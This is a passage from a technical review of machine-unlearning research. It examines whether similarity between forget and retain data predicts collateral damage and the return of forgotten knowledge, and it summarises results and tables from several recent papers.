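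Damage can still vary with entanglement when the unlearning method is held fixed. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) measures entanglement between concepts in image generators. It reports results for STEREO, a method for removing concepts, using a score where lower values mean more damage. The score was 31.96 for "castle", which had a measured entanglement of 0.27, and 1.81 for "dog", which had 0.89. The severity also depended on how strongly the method erased the concept.

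### Predicting damage from text alone

Su and colleagues tested a predictor on held-out data. Each of their 100 forget sets contains 50 Wikipedia passages on one topic. They unlearned each set from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model to match an adjusted version of its own outputs.

The broad pattern matches RippleBench. After gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.42 times on other topics. The order was the same for all six combinations of model and method. The contrast was weaker on a multiple-choice test with Llama and gradient ascent, where accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. Sharing a topic with the forget set therefore clearly affected perplexity but hardly affected the answers.

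Su and colleagues also report that damage varied by a factor of 2.15 across the 100 forget sets. This variation matters to a developer choosing between sets, but the number may be a mistake. It matches the ratio of 5.20 to 2.42, which the paper also gives, correctly, as the spread between the forget set and other topics.

The predictor uses 80 features of the texts. Some describe the forget set or the evaluation set alone, such as the length of the passages, the variety of their vocabulary and the spread of their embeddings. Others compare the two sets, for example by the distance between their average embeddings. All embeddings come from a small separate model, so the predictor doesn't use the hidden states or gradients of the model that will undergo unlearning.

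The predictor estimates ρ, the ratio of damage to forgetting. The table shows results for a random forest, one of three kinds of predictor in the study, on the nine development topics and the held-out tenth topic.

| Model and method | Variance explained, nine topics | Variance explained, tenth topic | Average error in ρ, tenth topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 82% | 57% | 0.07 |
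| Llama, NPO | 81% | 58% | 0.06 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 85% | 87% | 0.05 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 87% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Qwen, NPO | 53% | 51% | 0.06 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 82% | 89% | 0.05 |

The predictor explains at least half the variance on a new topic in every case, without using any information from inside the model. An entanglement score that requires hidden states or gradients would have to do better to justify the extra work.

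However, each row describes a separate predictor, trained on 90 unlearning runs with that model and method. Su and colleagues did not test whether a predictor trained on gradient ascent runs also works on NPO runs. The table therefore shows that text features help predict damage under all three methods, but not that the same formula works for all three. Su and colleagues say the most important features were stable across methods, but they list the coefficients of only one regression. Its strongest feature was the distance between the average embeddings, and damage was smaller when the sets were farther apart.

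It is also unclear how accurate the ranking is, because the paper gives two different sets of figures. In one comparison on Llama, the rank correlations between predicted and actual damage were 0.54 for gradient ascent, 0.56 for NPO and 0.59 for UNDIAL. Elsewhere, the best predictors reach 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on the same kind of test.

The high figures fit the table better, since explaining 82% of the variance requires an ordinary correlation of at least 0.90. A rank correlation of 0.54 is still possible if a few groups of pairs, such as same-topic and different-topic pairs, differ greatly and the predictor orders pairs poorly within each group. If so, the lower figures would be the better guide for someone comparing forget sets on similar topics. Reporting the correlation separately for same-topic pairs would show whether the predictor orders them poorly.

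### Losses that standard benchmarks miss

Both studies choose their retained questions by topic, so they could miss damage in unexpected places. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) searches for such damage. It defines a *knowledge hole* as a valid question, with an answer outside the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly.

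They looked for holes in the unlearned model's knowledge in two ways. First, they had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the forget set. If the forget set explains how to mix ingredients for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write varied questions that the unlearned model answers badly.

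They tested RMU on the WMDP biology data, and three other methods on 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drugs and weapons. LLMU combines gradient ascent with random answers and training on retained data. The other two methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each with a retain term. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10:

| Method | Keyword questions | Questions found by the search | MMLU accuracy |
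|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 5.9 → 1.1 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 7.3 → 2.3 | 6.1 → 1.1 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with retain term | 7.3 → 3.7 | 6.2 → 1.2 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 7.7 → 1.0 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The search kept only questions that the unlearned model had failed, so the scores near 1 don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. On the keyword questions, which are a fairer test, between 32% and 75% of the answers still got the lowest possible grade, while MMLU accuracy barely changed.

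The RMU result looks inconsistent with RippleBench, where the same method left much of the nearby knowledge intact. The models differ, but the form of the test may matter more. RippleBench is multiple-choice, with four options per question, while Ko and colleagues have the model write its own answers. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, the model unlearned with RMU produced gibberish, but it might still have picked the right option from a list. Krishnan and colleagues saw a similar gap in OLMo, which became worse at answering questions directly but not at multiple-choice tests.

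### Would similarity have found the holes?

Similarity to the forget set probably predicts where RMU does damage. The search mostly found failures on questions about virology, vaccines, diagnostics and treatments, all close to the forget set. For the other three methods, it found failures on food, folklore, entertainment and everyday life. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the model could no longer explain how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and after NPO it broke down when asked how to catch a butterfly. A ranking by similarity to drugs and weapons would have placed the butterfly question near the bottom.

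This contrast is not enough to show that one score can't serve both RMU and gradient ascent, because the RMU test also used a different forget set, base model and set of starting questions for the search. For the other three methods, most of the starting questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that includes myths and superstitions, which may be why so many of the failures concern folklore. Running all four methods with the same forget set, base model and starting questions would show how much of the contrast comes from the method.

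Similarity of topic may also be the wrong kind of similarity for predicting these holes. The forget set consisted of requests and answers, and many of the damaged questions ask for the best way to do something. A score based on wording could have ranked them higher than a score based on subject, as Chang and Lee's results on similarly worded questions suggest. Ko and colleagues did not test whether either kind of similarity predicts the size of the loss. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hole as damage to inputs near the forget set, so it can't answer that question for models that also process images.

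To protect the knowledge that LLMU was known to damage, Ko and colleagues added 600 questions from the search and 100 keyword questions to its retain set and unlearned again. The average grade on those 600 rose only from 1.1 to 2.2, and a new search found new failures that were just as severe. A ranking of examples at risk would therefore help most if it identified whole areas that need protection, since the individual questions are only samples from them.

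### Forecasts based on earlier damage

A developer who has already run some unlearning can also use the damage it caused to predict future damage. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where learning something new makes a model forget old examples. *What Will My Model Forget?* trains a forecaster to predict whether correcting an error will make the model forget a particular older example. The forecaster learns from pairs of corrected errors and older examples, labeled by whether the correction caused forgetting, and then makes predictions for new pairs.

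*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) arranges past measurements of forgetting in a table, with a row for each task the model learned and a column for each older example. It predicts forgetting for a new task by matrix completion, which fills in missing entries from patterns in the known ones. The method works if a few patterns explain most of the table.

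In the simplest case there is only one pattern, and each entry is the task's harshness multiplied by the example's fragility. Suppose an earlier run lowered accuracy on three subjects by 2, 4 and 10 points. If a new run lowers accuracy on the first by 3 points, the predicted drops for the other two are 6 and 15 points. This prediction doesn't require measuring how similar the new task is to the subjects.

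Unlearning may have some of this structure. Su and colleagues found that some forget topics did more damage to all other topics, and that some evaluation topics were more vulnerable whichever topic the model was forgetting. In experiments by Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, a retained example's own loss or gradient length predicted its change about as well as its overlap with the forget set did. Matrix completion would be a useful baseline for entanglement scores, but neither fine-tuning study tests it on unlearning.

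### Ranking and size

If two methods rank the retained examples differently, there is a limit to how well any single score can predict both. Let r be the rank correlation between the damage from one method and the damage from the other. The highest rank correlation that a single score can have with both at once is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}} .$$

The limit is 0.87 if r is 0.5, 0.71 if the two rankings are unrelated, and 0.5 if r is −0.5. A predictor can therefore correlate at 0.6 with the damage from each of two methods even when they damage quite different examples, so moderate success on several methods doesn't prove that the methods share a ranking.

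Neither Su and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues report r, though they could calculate it for each pair of their methods (three and eight methods, respectively), since each study tests its methods on the same questions or passages. Their results do support a coarse ranking, since every method in both studies damages knowledge on the target's topic more than knowledge on distant topics. No comparable evidence supports a finer ranking within the topic. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* found opposite correlations for two methods, and although these concern forgotten facts, they make it risky to assume that retained facts keep the same order of damage from one method to another.

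The size of the harm transfers much less well between methods. Zhao and colleagues noted that performance fell by very different amounts across unlearning methods as the Entanglement Score rose, although their performance measure also counts failures to forget. In Su and colleagues' runs, gradient ascent raised perplexity many times more than NPO or UNDIAL did. Dividing the harm by the amount of forgetting removes part of this difference, but to predict the final loss of accuracy, a developer still needs to know how much forgetting the method will cause.

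Even with the same method, model and data, the damage can vary widely. Ko and colleagues ran LLMU with three random seeds, updating all the model's parameters. The average grade on the keyword questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. A score computed before unlearning can't predict that variation, because its inputs are the same for every seed.

The stopping point matters just as much. In a single LLMU run, the share of harmful answers on the forget set fell from 54% at step 400 to 4% at step 600, while the average grade on the keyword questions fell only from 7.2 to 7.0. By step 740, the remaining harmful answers (two of the 50 in the forget set) were gone, and the grade had dropped to 3.4. A developer who used the first 600 steps to estimate the damage would have expected almost no damage.

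## Whether similarity predicts the return of forgotten knowledge

Collateral damage is visible as soon as unlearning ends, but the return of forgotten knowledge, or *relearning*, depends on what happens to the model afterward. For example, a company may fine-tune an unlearned model on its own documents and find that the model again answers questions it had stopped answering. If those documents contain none of the forgotten answers, researchers call this *benign relearning*.

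Benign relearning can happen only if unlearning left the knowledge in the model. Unlearning can cause *removal*, after which the model would need to learn the information again from data that contain it, or *suppression*, where the model still holds the information but doesn't express it. Both can produce the same wrong answers right after unlearning. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) gives an example from image classifiers, where unlearning methods mainly changed the last layer and kept the original model's hidden states. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that an erased concept can re-emerge even when the model is later trained on unrelated data.

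### Why relearning differs from damage

One small step of gradient ascent on a forget example raises the retained loss by about η⟨∇ℓ_r, ∇ℓ_f⟩. If θ_u stands for the unlearned model's parameters, one small step of ordinary training on a later example r changes the forget loss by about

$$\ell_f(\theta_u-\eta\nabla\ell_r)-\ell_f(\theta_u)\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell_f(\theta_u),\nabla\ell_r(\theta_u)\rangle .$$

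Both formulas contain the same kind of inner product, so one score could in principle predict both outcomes. But unlearning changes the gradients before relearning starts, and r now comes from later training data that the developer may never see.

Forget loss can also fall during further training without old knowledge returning. Even a model that never saw the forget set may improve on the forget questions, perhaps by learning how to format its answers. A fair test therefore gives the retraining reference the same further training and subtracts its improvement from the unlearned model's.

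Two models can give identical outputs and still respond differently to further training. In this example, a model's output is the inner product of its weights and the hidden state, and the training step adds half of the later example's hidden state to the weights:

| | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the forget example | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Hidden state of the later example | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
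| Weights | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Output on the forget example | 0 | 0 |
| Output on the later example | 1 | 1 |
| Output on the forget example after the step | 0 | 0.5 |

The unlearned model cancels the forget example's output with a negative weight, and training on the later example partly undoes the cancellation. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*. Suppose two models agree on a set of inputs, and the last layer of each is then updated once on one of those inputs. The models will still agree on the whole set, whichever input is used, only if the inner products between the inputs' hidden states are the same in both models.

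Real models show that damage and relearning can come apart. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by whether it harms retained knowledge and whether later training reverses it. They sent the language model Yi-6B 100 unlearning requests in a row, using gradient ascent, and then trained it briefly on the forget set. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Learning rate | Forget set: original → unlearned → relearned | Retain set: original → unlearned → relearned |
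|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |

Both runs wrecked the model, but the damage was reversible in only one. Measuring only collateral damage would have given little warning of this difference. Much of what returned in the first run was probably the general ability to process text, since retained accuracy rose just as sharply. Xu and colleagues don't give a retrained model the same further training, so the size of the recovery doesn't show how much specific knowledge had survived.

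### The case for shared topic

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for cases where forget and retain data overlap. Some of its prompts combine a forget question with a retained question. When models that had unlearned Harry Potter or facts about famous people were given these prompts, their answers to the retained question overlapped with the original answer only a third to a half as much as when they were asked that question alone. But the paper doesn't report how the original model scores on the combined prompts, so some of this drop may come from asking two questions at once.

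The other part tests benign relearning with texts of high, middle and low relevance to the forgotten subject. For Harry Potter, these are a description of the character, general text about wizards and magic, and Lorem Ipsum, which is meaningless filler. For WMDP, the middle-relevance text covers college biology. For RWKU (a set of questions about famous people), the high-relevance text is about films and celebrities, and the middle-relevance text is about car brands.

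Hu and colleagues scored each answer by how much of the original model's answer it reproduced in the same word order, from 0 to 1. These are averages over gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB:

| Benchmark | After unlearning | After high-relevance text | After middle-relevance text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| RWKU | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

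They conclude that recovery seems to correlate with relevance. The Harry Potter and WMDP results fit this well, but the RWKU results don't, because text about cars restored almost as much knowledge about famous people as text about celebrities did. They also write that relearning raised the score in every case, but the filler lowered it for all three methods on RWKU.

### What remains when the training steps are equal

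*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found two problems with this comparison. BLUR trained the model for one pass through each text, so longer texts gave it more updates. The scores also rose and fell during training, so the ranking of the texts depended on when training stopped. On WMDP after unlearning with NPO, for example, the college biology text overtook the high-relevance text after two steps.

The researchers repeated the experiments with the same number of steps for every text in a benchmark, and took the best score at any step. They used gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a retain term. High-relevance text lost most of its advantage. Middle-relevance text often restored nearly as much, and on Harry Potter the filler did about as well as the other two texts. The best score measures how much can return at some point in training, which may be more than a typical run would restore.

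The high-relevance Harry Potter text also gives Harry's date of birth, and one of the test questions asks for his birthday, even though BLUR's relearning texts are meant to contain no answers. Some of the apparent recovery could therefore be new learning.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes similarity of wording as a better explanation, and measures it with the same character-based score as Chang and Lee. On Harry Potter, the three texts scored 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 for similarity to the forgotten material, in line with their similar effects. But the scores differ little between texts on every benchmark, and the filler scores about 0.18 even against English text unrelated to it in meaning. Most of each score probably reflects chance overlap between letters. The repeated experiments are therefore better evidence that topic is not the explanation than that wording is.

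Xu and colleagues also compared equal amounts of different kinds of later training data, using a model whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen from 78.9% to zero. With 30% as many examples as the forget set, accuracy rose to 75.8% when the examples came from the forget set, 11.2% when they came from retained data, and 6.5% when they were unrelated. With 100% as many, it rose to 79.2%, 75.9% and 65.7%, respectively. Closeness to the forgotten data therefore affected the speed of recovery much more than its final level.

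### Same topic against same wording

To separate topic from wording, the researchers behind *Rethinking Benign Relearning* turned to TOFU, which BLUR had left out of its relearning tests because graded relevance is hard to define for invented people. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten fictitious authors and tested whether it could still give the authors' full names when asked about someone born in a certain place on a certain date. They then trained it on one of two sets:

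- The *same-topic set* has the other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or what they write. Its average wording similarity to the test questions and answers is 0.23.
- The *same-wording set* asks for the full names of different authors. Its average similarity is 0.45.

Same-wording data restored more names than same-topic data after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, same-topic data restored no names, while same-wording data brought names back within a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other two methods, but same-wording data could still restore all the names. Same-wording data also restored more names when unlearning changed all the parameters instead of a small added set.

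For one configuration, whose unlearning method the paper doesn't specify, the share of names restored was as follows:

| Further training steps | Same-topic data | Same-wording data |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

A model trained without the ten authors recovered 0% after either set, so the names must have survived unlearning in some form. The same-topic result is also surprising because those questions often contain the forgotten name, although they ask for facts about the author and the test asks for the name.

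The two sets differ in more than wording. Every answer in the same-wording set is a name, so training on it may make the model better at giving names in general. Chang and Lee's experiments on damage had the same weakness.

Two follow-up experiments leave it unclear whether similarity predicts the return of forgotten knowledge. In the first, training on questions about other fictional worlds restored answers about Harry Potter better than training on descriptive prose about him did. But the questions also taught the model to answer questions, and some scores ended above the original model's, so recovered knowledge alone can't explain the improvement.

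The second experiment used a scientific article from the WMDP forget set. Text that imitated the article restored much more forgotten knowledge than questions that imitated the test did, so practice with the test format can't be the whole explanation. But the imitation kept the names of the enzymes the article is about, so it shared some of the article's topic as well as its wording.

These results also do not rule out an effect of topic in other settings. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel to explain how text on a related topic could restore knowledge without containing the deleted examples. The theory covers knowledge learned in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

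### The template and the name

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* explains the effect of wording by dividing each answer into a *template*, such as "The author's full name is", and the name itself. Many answers in the forget set share a template, so their gradients reinforce one another on those words. Each name appears in few answers. The researchers tracked

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{\text{average loss on template tokens}}{\text{average loss on name tokens}} .$$

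The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means the template became harder for the model to produce relative to the name. If the model can't begin the sentence, it never reaches the name. Later training on other authors' names restores the template, and the model can then produce the forgotten name.

A direct test supports this account by showing that unlearning had suppressed most of the forgotten names rather than removed them. When the researchers gave the unlearned model the beginning of the answer, it completed about 90% of the names, even at stages where it rarely gave them in reply to the question alone.

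Shared templates may also connect relearning to collateral damage. An update that suppresses "The author's full name is" will probably make the model worse at naming retained authors, and training on those authors would then repair the template for the forgotten ones. If so, training on retained questions that unlearning heavily damages may also be an effective way to restore forgotten knowledge. This is a guess, because the study doesn't measure both outcomes for the same questions.

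### Varying the wording of the forget set

If repeated wording causes the problem, varied wording should reduce it. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions about names in many styles and left the answers unchanged. They removed rewrites that changed the meaning or were too alike, then unlearned the new set with gradient ascent. The average similarity between the forget questions and the questions in the same-wording set fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

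After 50 unlearning steps on the varied questions, same-wording data restored no names. Giving the model the beginning of the answer restored 30% of the names after 25 steps but none later. The loss ratio settled near 1, so the method now acted about equally on templates and names. Rewrites from Llama-3-8B, a smaller open model, gave nearly the same protection.

Retained performance improved as well, according to the average of three scores for answer overlap, answer probability and preference for true answers:

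| Knowledge tested | Original forget set | Varied forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Other fictitious authors | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| General facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The researchers attribute the improvement to faster forgetting, which requires fewer damaging updates. Performance improved most on questions about the other fictitious authors, but the model still gave the correct answers an average probability of only 0.06, up from 0.004. Varying the wording therefore reduced this very severe damage but did not come close to preventing it.

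The relearning test was also easier for the varied set in one respect, because the relearning questions kept the original wording, which no longer matched the questions used in unlearning. A harder test would use relearning data that resemble the rewrites. The results from giving the model the beginning of the answer are more convincing, because they test whether it can still produce the name without relying on a particular relearning set.

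The remedy requires text that can be reworded. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models that store facts as triples, such as a person, a relation and a place. A triple can't be reworded, so protection has to come from how the model stores the facts.

### Similarity measured after unlearning

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also compares the two sets inside the model. It averages the hidden states at the last token of each set's examples and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the one for the test questions. It does the same for the loss gradients. The same-wording set had higher cosine similarity on both measures under all three unlearning methods. The paper plots these values but doesn't list them.

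Both cosines come from the unlearned model, so they don't show that a score taken before unlearning predicts relearning. Unlearning may itself have created part of the similarity, for example by pushing every question that asks for a full name into the same damaged region. The comparison also has only two sets for each method, and wording, hidden states and gradients all rank them the same way, so it can't show which of the three is the best predictor.

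Wording similarity doesn't need a model, so a developer could calculate it before unlearning. But it requires the later training data, which the developer of an openly released model won't have.

### Signs of suppressed knowledge

Another approach ignores the later data and looks for knowledge that remains in the unlearned model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. Its score, J-Access, covers only cases where the model is given a question that points to a forgotten author and doesn't say the name. For these cases, the method translates hidden states from the middle and later layers into candidate words and checks whether the top ten include part of the name. A score of 0 matches a model trained without the forgotten authors, and 1 matches the original model.

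Across 398 unlearned models from eight methods, the median score was 0.69. To test whether the score predicts relearning, Song and colleagues trained a sample of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They subtracted the improvement of the retraining reference after the same training. J-Access had the following rank correlations with recovery:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
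|---|---|
| Share of answers that returned, all tested models | +0.35 |
| Share of answers that returned, within each method | +0.45 |
| Share of answers that returned, with a version of the score that also checks for words from the answers | +0.71 |
| Number of training steps until recovery | −0.70 |
| Share of answers that returned, only models that had passed a test of forgetting | +0.18 |

The score predicts the speed of recovery fairly well. This could be useful because *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes relearning time as a measure of unlearning. But the correlation was weakest among models that appeared to have forgotten successfully, which are the ones a developer would consider releasing.

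J-Access couldn't predict which facts would return. In the analysis the researchers had fixed in advance, its AUC for single facts was 0.504, about chance. The best other score, the probability of the answer before relearning, reached only 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a route that many facts share, so relearning a few facts reopens it for others. The template account in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* is similar, but neither study tests whether the two describe the same mechanism.

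All these models were made from the same original model with the same forget set, so a score computed before unlearning is the same for all of them. Yet among the versions that Song and colleagues examined most closely, the share of answers that returned ranged from 0% to 80%. Two versions produced by RMU differed by almost 70 percentage points, so knowing the method isn't enough to predict the result either. Changing the hidden states can also affect the outcome. For example, Tang and Khanna's contrastive method slowed relearning.

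J-Access stopped being useful when the researchers trained a model to lower it. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned rose from 28% to 39%. The training apparently kept the score from detecting knowledge that remained in the model.

### How far the hidden states have moved

Xu and colleagues predict how reversible unlearning is from how far it moves the hidden states. They measure the distance between the unlearned and original models' hidden states along the two directions in which the original states vary most, then average it over layers. In the Yi-6B runs with gradient ascent, the two models with average distances of 9.6 and 11.5 recovered almost completely, while the one with a distance of 133 recovered almost nothing. But the three runs also used different learning rates, and the learning rate alone would have distinguished the two that recovered from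 the one that didn't.

The distance predicts recovery less reliably across methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one gradient ascent run moved the hidden states by 2.56, and later training on the forget set brought accuracy back to 77.2%. An NPO run moved them by 1.26, but accuracy returned to only 43.6%.

Large movements are a poor target because they often come with a general collapse. Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, targeted forgetting with a method that updates only the most influential parameters. It lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 37.8%, and later training on retained data raised it only to 46.9%. Accuracy on retained data fell by almost ten points. The later training data included nothing from the forget set, so this test was milder than their others.

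Dolgova and colleagues measure distance from the retrained model instead. They deleted 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and applied eight unlearning methods to a small vision transformer. They then froze the hidden states and trained a new output layer on the retained pictures and half of the deleted ones. For most methods, the more the hidden states had differed from the retrained model's, the more accuracy on the deleted pictures differed from the retrained model's after this training. Accuracy could be higher or lower than the retrained model's, so a model may relearn too much or too little.

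They also edited the hidden states of a model unlearned with SalUn, adding patterns that the retrained model had and removing patterns that it lacked. This brought the unlearned model's relearning closer to the retrained model's. Adding random patterns in place of the missing ones helped less, so the mismatch is probably a cause of the difference in relearning. Measuring the mismatch requires retrained models, so it is useful for research but not for making forecasts about large language models.

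The result may also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones after the same further training. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained one did, but on photographs of celebrities they all produced more.

None of these studies tests whether similarity scores measured in the original model predict how much forgotten knowledge returns when the unlearned model is trained further. Such a test would need several further-training datasets that vary independently in topic, wording and type of answer, with the same number of training steps on each. It would also need a comparison model, retrained without the forget data and then trained on the same datasets. TOFU already supplies the retrained model, so the experiment looks feasible at small scale.

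## Choosing what to remove before unlearning

Before unlearning starts, a developer can still choose which examples to forget, how to group them, how strongly to unlearn each one, and which retained examples to protect. Su and colleagues see their damage predictor as a way to decide which candidate forget sets deserve a full trial, not as a substitute for the trial. Other researchers use a score to change the forget set or the training run directly. Any such change might reduce damage regardless of which score was used, so testing a score requires comparing its results with those of a random or simpler choice.

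### Pruning the forget set

In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) remove unusual examples from the forget set before unlearning because they had noticed that forget topics with widely spread hidden states did more damage. Across topics, this spread had a correlation of −0.71 with the model's performance on other knowledge after unlearning. Gradient similarity between a forget topic and MMLU had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the fall in MMLU accuracy.

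To find unusual examples, they take the hidden state at the last token of each question and run an *isolation forest*. This algorithm cuts the set of points at random places, again and again, until every point is alone. Outliers need few cuts. The score is

$$2^{-h/c},$$

where h is the average number of cuts that isolate the point and c is the number expected for a set of that size. A point that needs the expected number scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many scores 0.71. Patil and colleagues drop the 10% of examples with the highest scores and unlearn the rest.

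The score ignores the retain set, so it doesn't measure entanglement in the usual sense. It is closest to the part of the Entanglement Score (ES) that measures spread within the forget set. It can't distinguish an outlier that lies among retained examples from one that is far from all other examples.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with six topics of short factual questions, and compared it with unlearning the whole set and with a random subset of the same size. For each run, they plotted retained performance against forgetting over successive passes through the data, and took the area under the curve. Higher is better:

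| Method | Neighbouring questions: whole set | Random subset | Pruned set | Overall performance: whole set | Random subset | Pruned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Refusal training | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Pruning beat both alternatives every time, so the gain doesn't come from having fewer examples. However, the gain is small for the closest knowledge. After ten passes of gradient ascent, the score on neighbouring questions had fallen from 0.82 to 0.14 with the whole set and to 0.19 with the pruned set, so pruning prevented about 7% of the loss.

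It is also unclear whether pruning helps because it lowers spread. Two other standard ways of finding outliers gave areas of 0.55 on neighbouring questions, slightly worse than no pruning. If removing outliers helped by reducing spread, those methods should have helped too. The correlation across topics is weak support because there were only six topics. Their spread had a correlation of −0.61 with the area for overall performance, but six unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that strong about one time in five.

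The model mostly forgot the pruned examples anyway. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 1.00 to 0.05 under gradient ascent, 0.13 under refusal training and 0.23 under NPO. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar result for RMU on the WMDP data. With enough training, unlearning a random 5% of the forget set removed about as much hazardous knowledge as unlearning the full set, and left general performance about the same. Unlearning therefore tends to affect the forget set's whole topic, not only the examples in it. A developer who wants the model to keep part of a topic probably has to protect that part explicitly, because leaving it out of the forget set may make little difference.

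Pruning made the forget set more uniform by dropping some facts. The earlier finding that varied wording reduced both damage and relearning came from rewriting the questions while keeping every fact. The two findings therefore need not conflict, and the methods might work together, though neither study combined them.

### Splitting it into groups

Zhao and colleagues keep the whole forget set but divide it into groups of similar examples and unlearn one group at a time. Groups not yet unlearned stay in the retain set. In their main test, the forget set combined the 1,000 least memorised training images, the 1,000 with memorisation scores closest to 0.5, and the 1,000 most memorised. As a control, they split the same 3,000 images into three random groups.

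The table gives "tug-of-war" scores, where higher is better. L1-sparse fine-tunes on retained data with a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero.

| Method | CIFAR-10: all at once | Random groups | Sorted groups | CIFAR-100: all at once | Random groups | Sorted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| L1-sparse | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
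| NegGrad+ | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Random splitting never helped and usually made results much worse, so the sorting must account for the improvement. Splitting also lets a developer choose a different method for each group. On CIFAR-10, the best combination scored 0.965. It did nothing about the least memorised images, used fine-tuning for the middle group and used SalUn for the most memorised. Zhao and colleagues chose this combination from earlier results on the same dataset. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was best for every group, so the best combination for one dataset doesn't automatically transfer to another.

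This is good evidence for sorting by memorisation, but it isn't much evidence about entanglement, since all three groups had fairly high ES. Zhao and colleagues leave splitting by entanglement to future work. Their forget set was also unusually easy to sort, because they built it from three separate ranges of memorisation.

### Weighting examples by similarity to retained data

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Aware Unlearning*, use similarity to decide how hard to push on each forget example. They average the hidden states of the retain set into one vector and compute its cosine with each forget example. In a batch of forget examples, example i gets the weight

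$$w_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(k\,e^{-\cos_i}\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(k\,e^{-\cos_j}\big)},$$

where k controls how unequal the weights are. With k = 1 and two examples whose cosines are 0.9 and 0.3, the weights are 0.42 and 0.58. The example closer to the retained data gets the weaker push. The reasoning is that a retrained model could probably still answer questions that resemble its training data, so the unlearned model doesn't need to change its answers to them as much.

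The full method also includes a penalty meant to stop excessive forgetting, but Liu and colleagues report results for the weights alone, using NPO with a retain term on TOFU. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a test for whether the unlearned model differs from a retrained model on the forget questions, so a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence that they differ.

| Model and share of authors forgotten | Forget quality: without → with weights | Retained performance: without → with weights |
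|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.09 → 0.63 | 0.416 → 0.411 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.00003 → 0.40 | 0.420 → 0.421 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.00008 → 0.71 | 0.591 → 0.606 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | Below 0.00001 → 0.29 | 0.561 → 0.572 |

The improvement is mostly in forgetting. Across the 24 combinations of method, model and forget set, retained performance rose in 18 and fell in five, usually by very little. With the other three methods, forget quality stayed below 0.01 whenever the forget set contained 5% or 10% of the authors.

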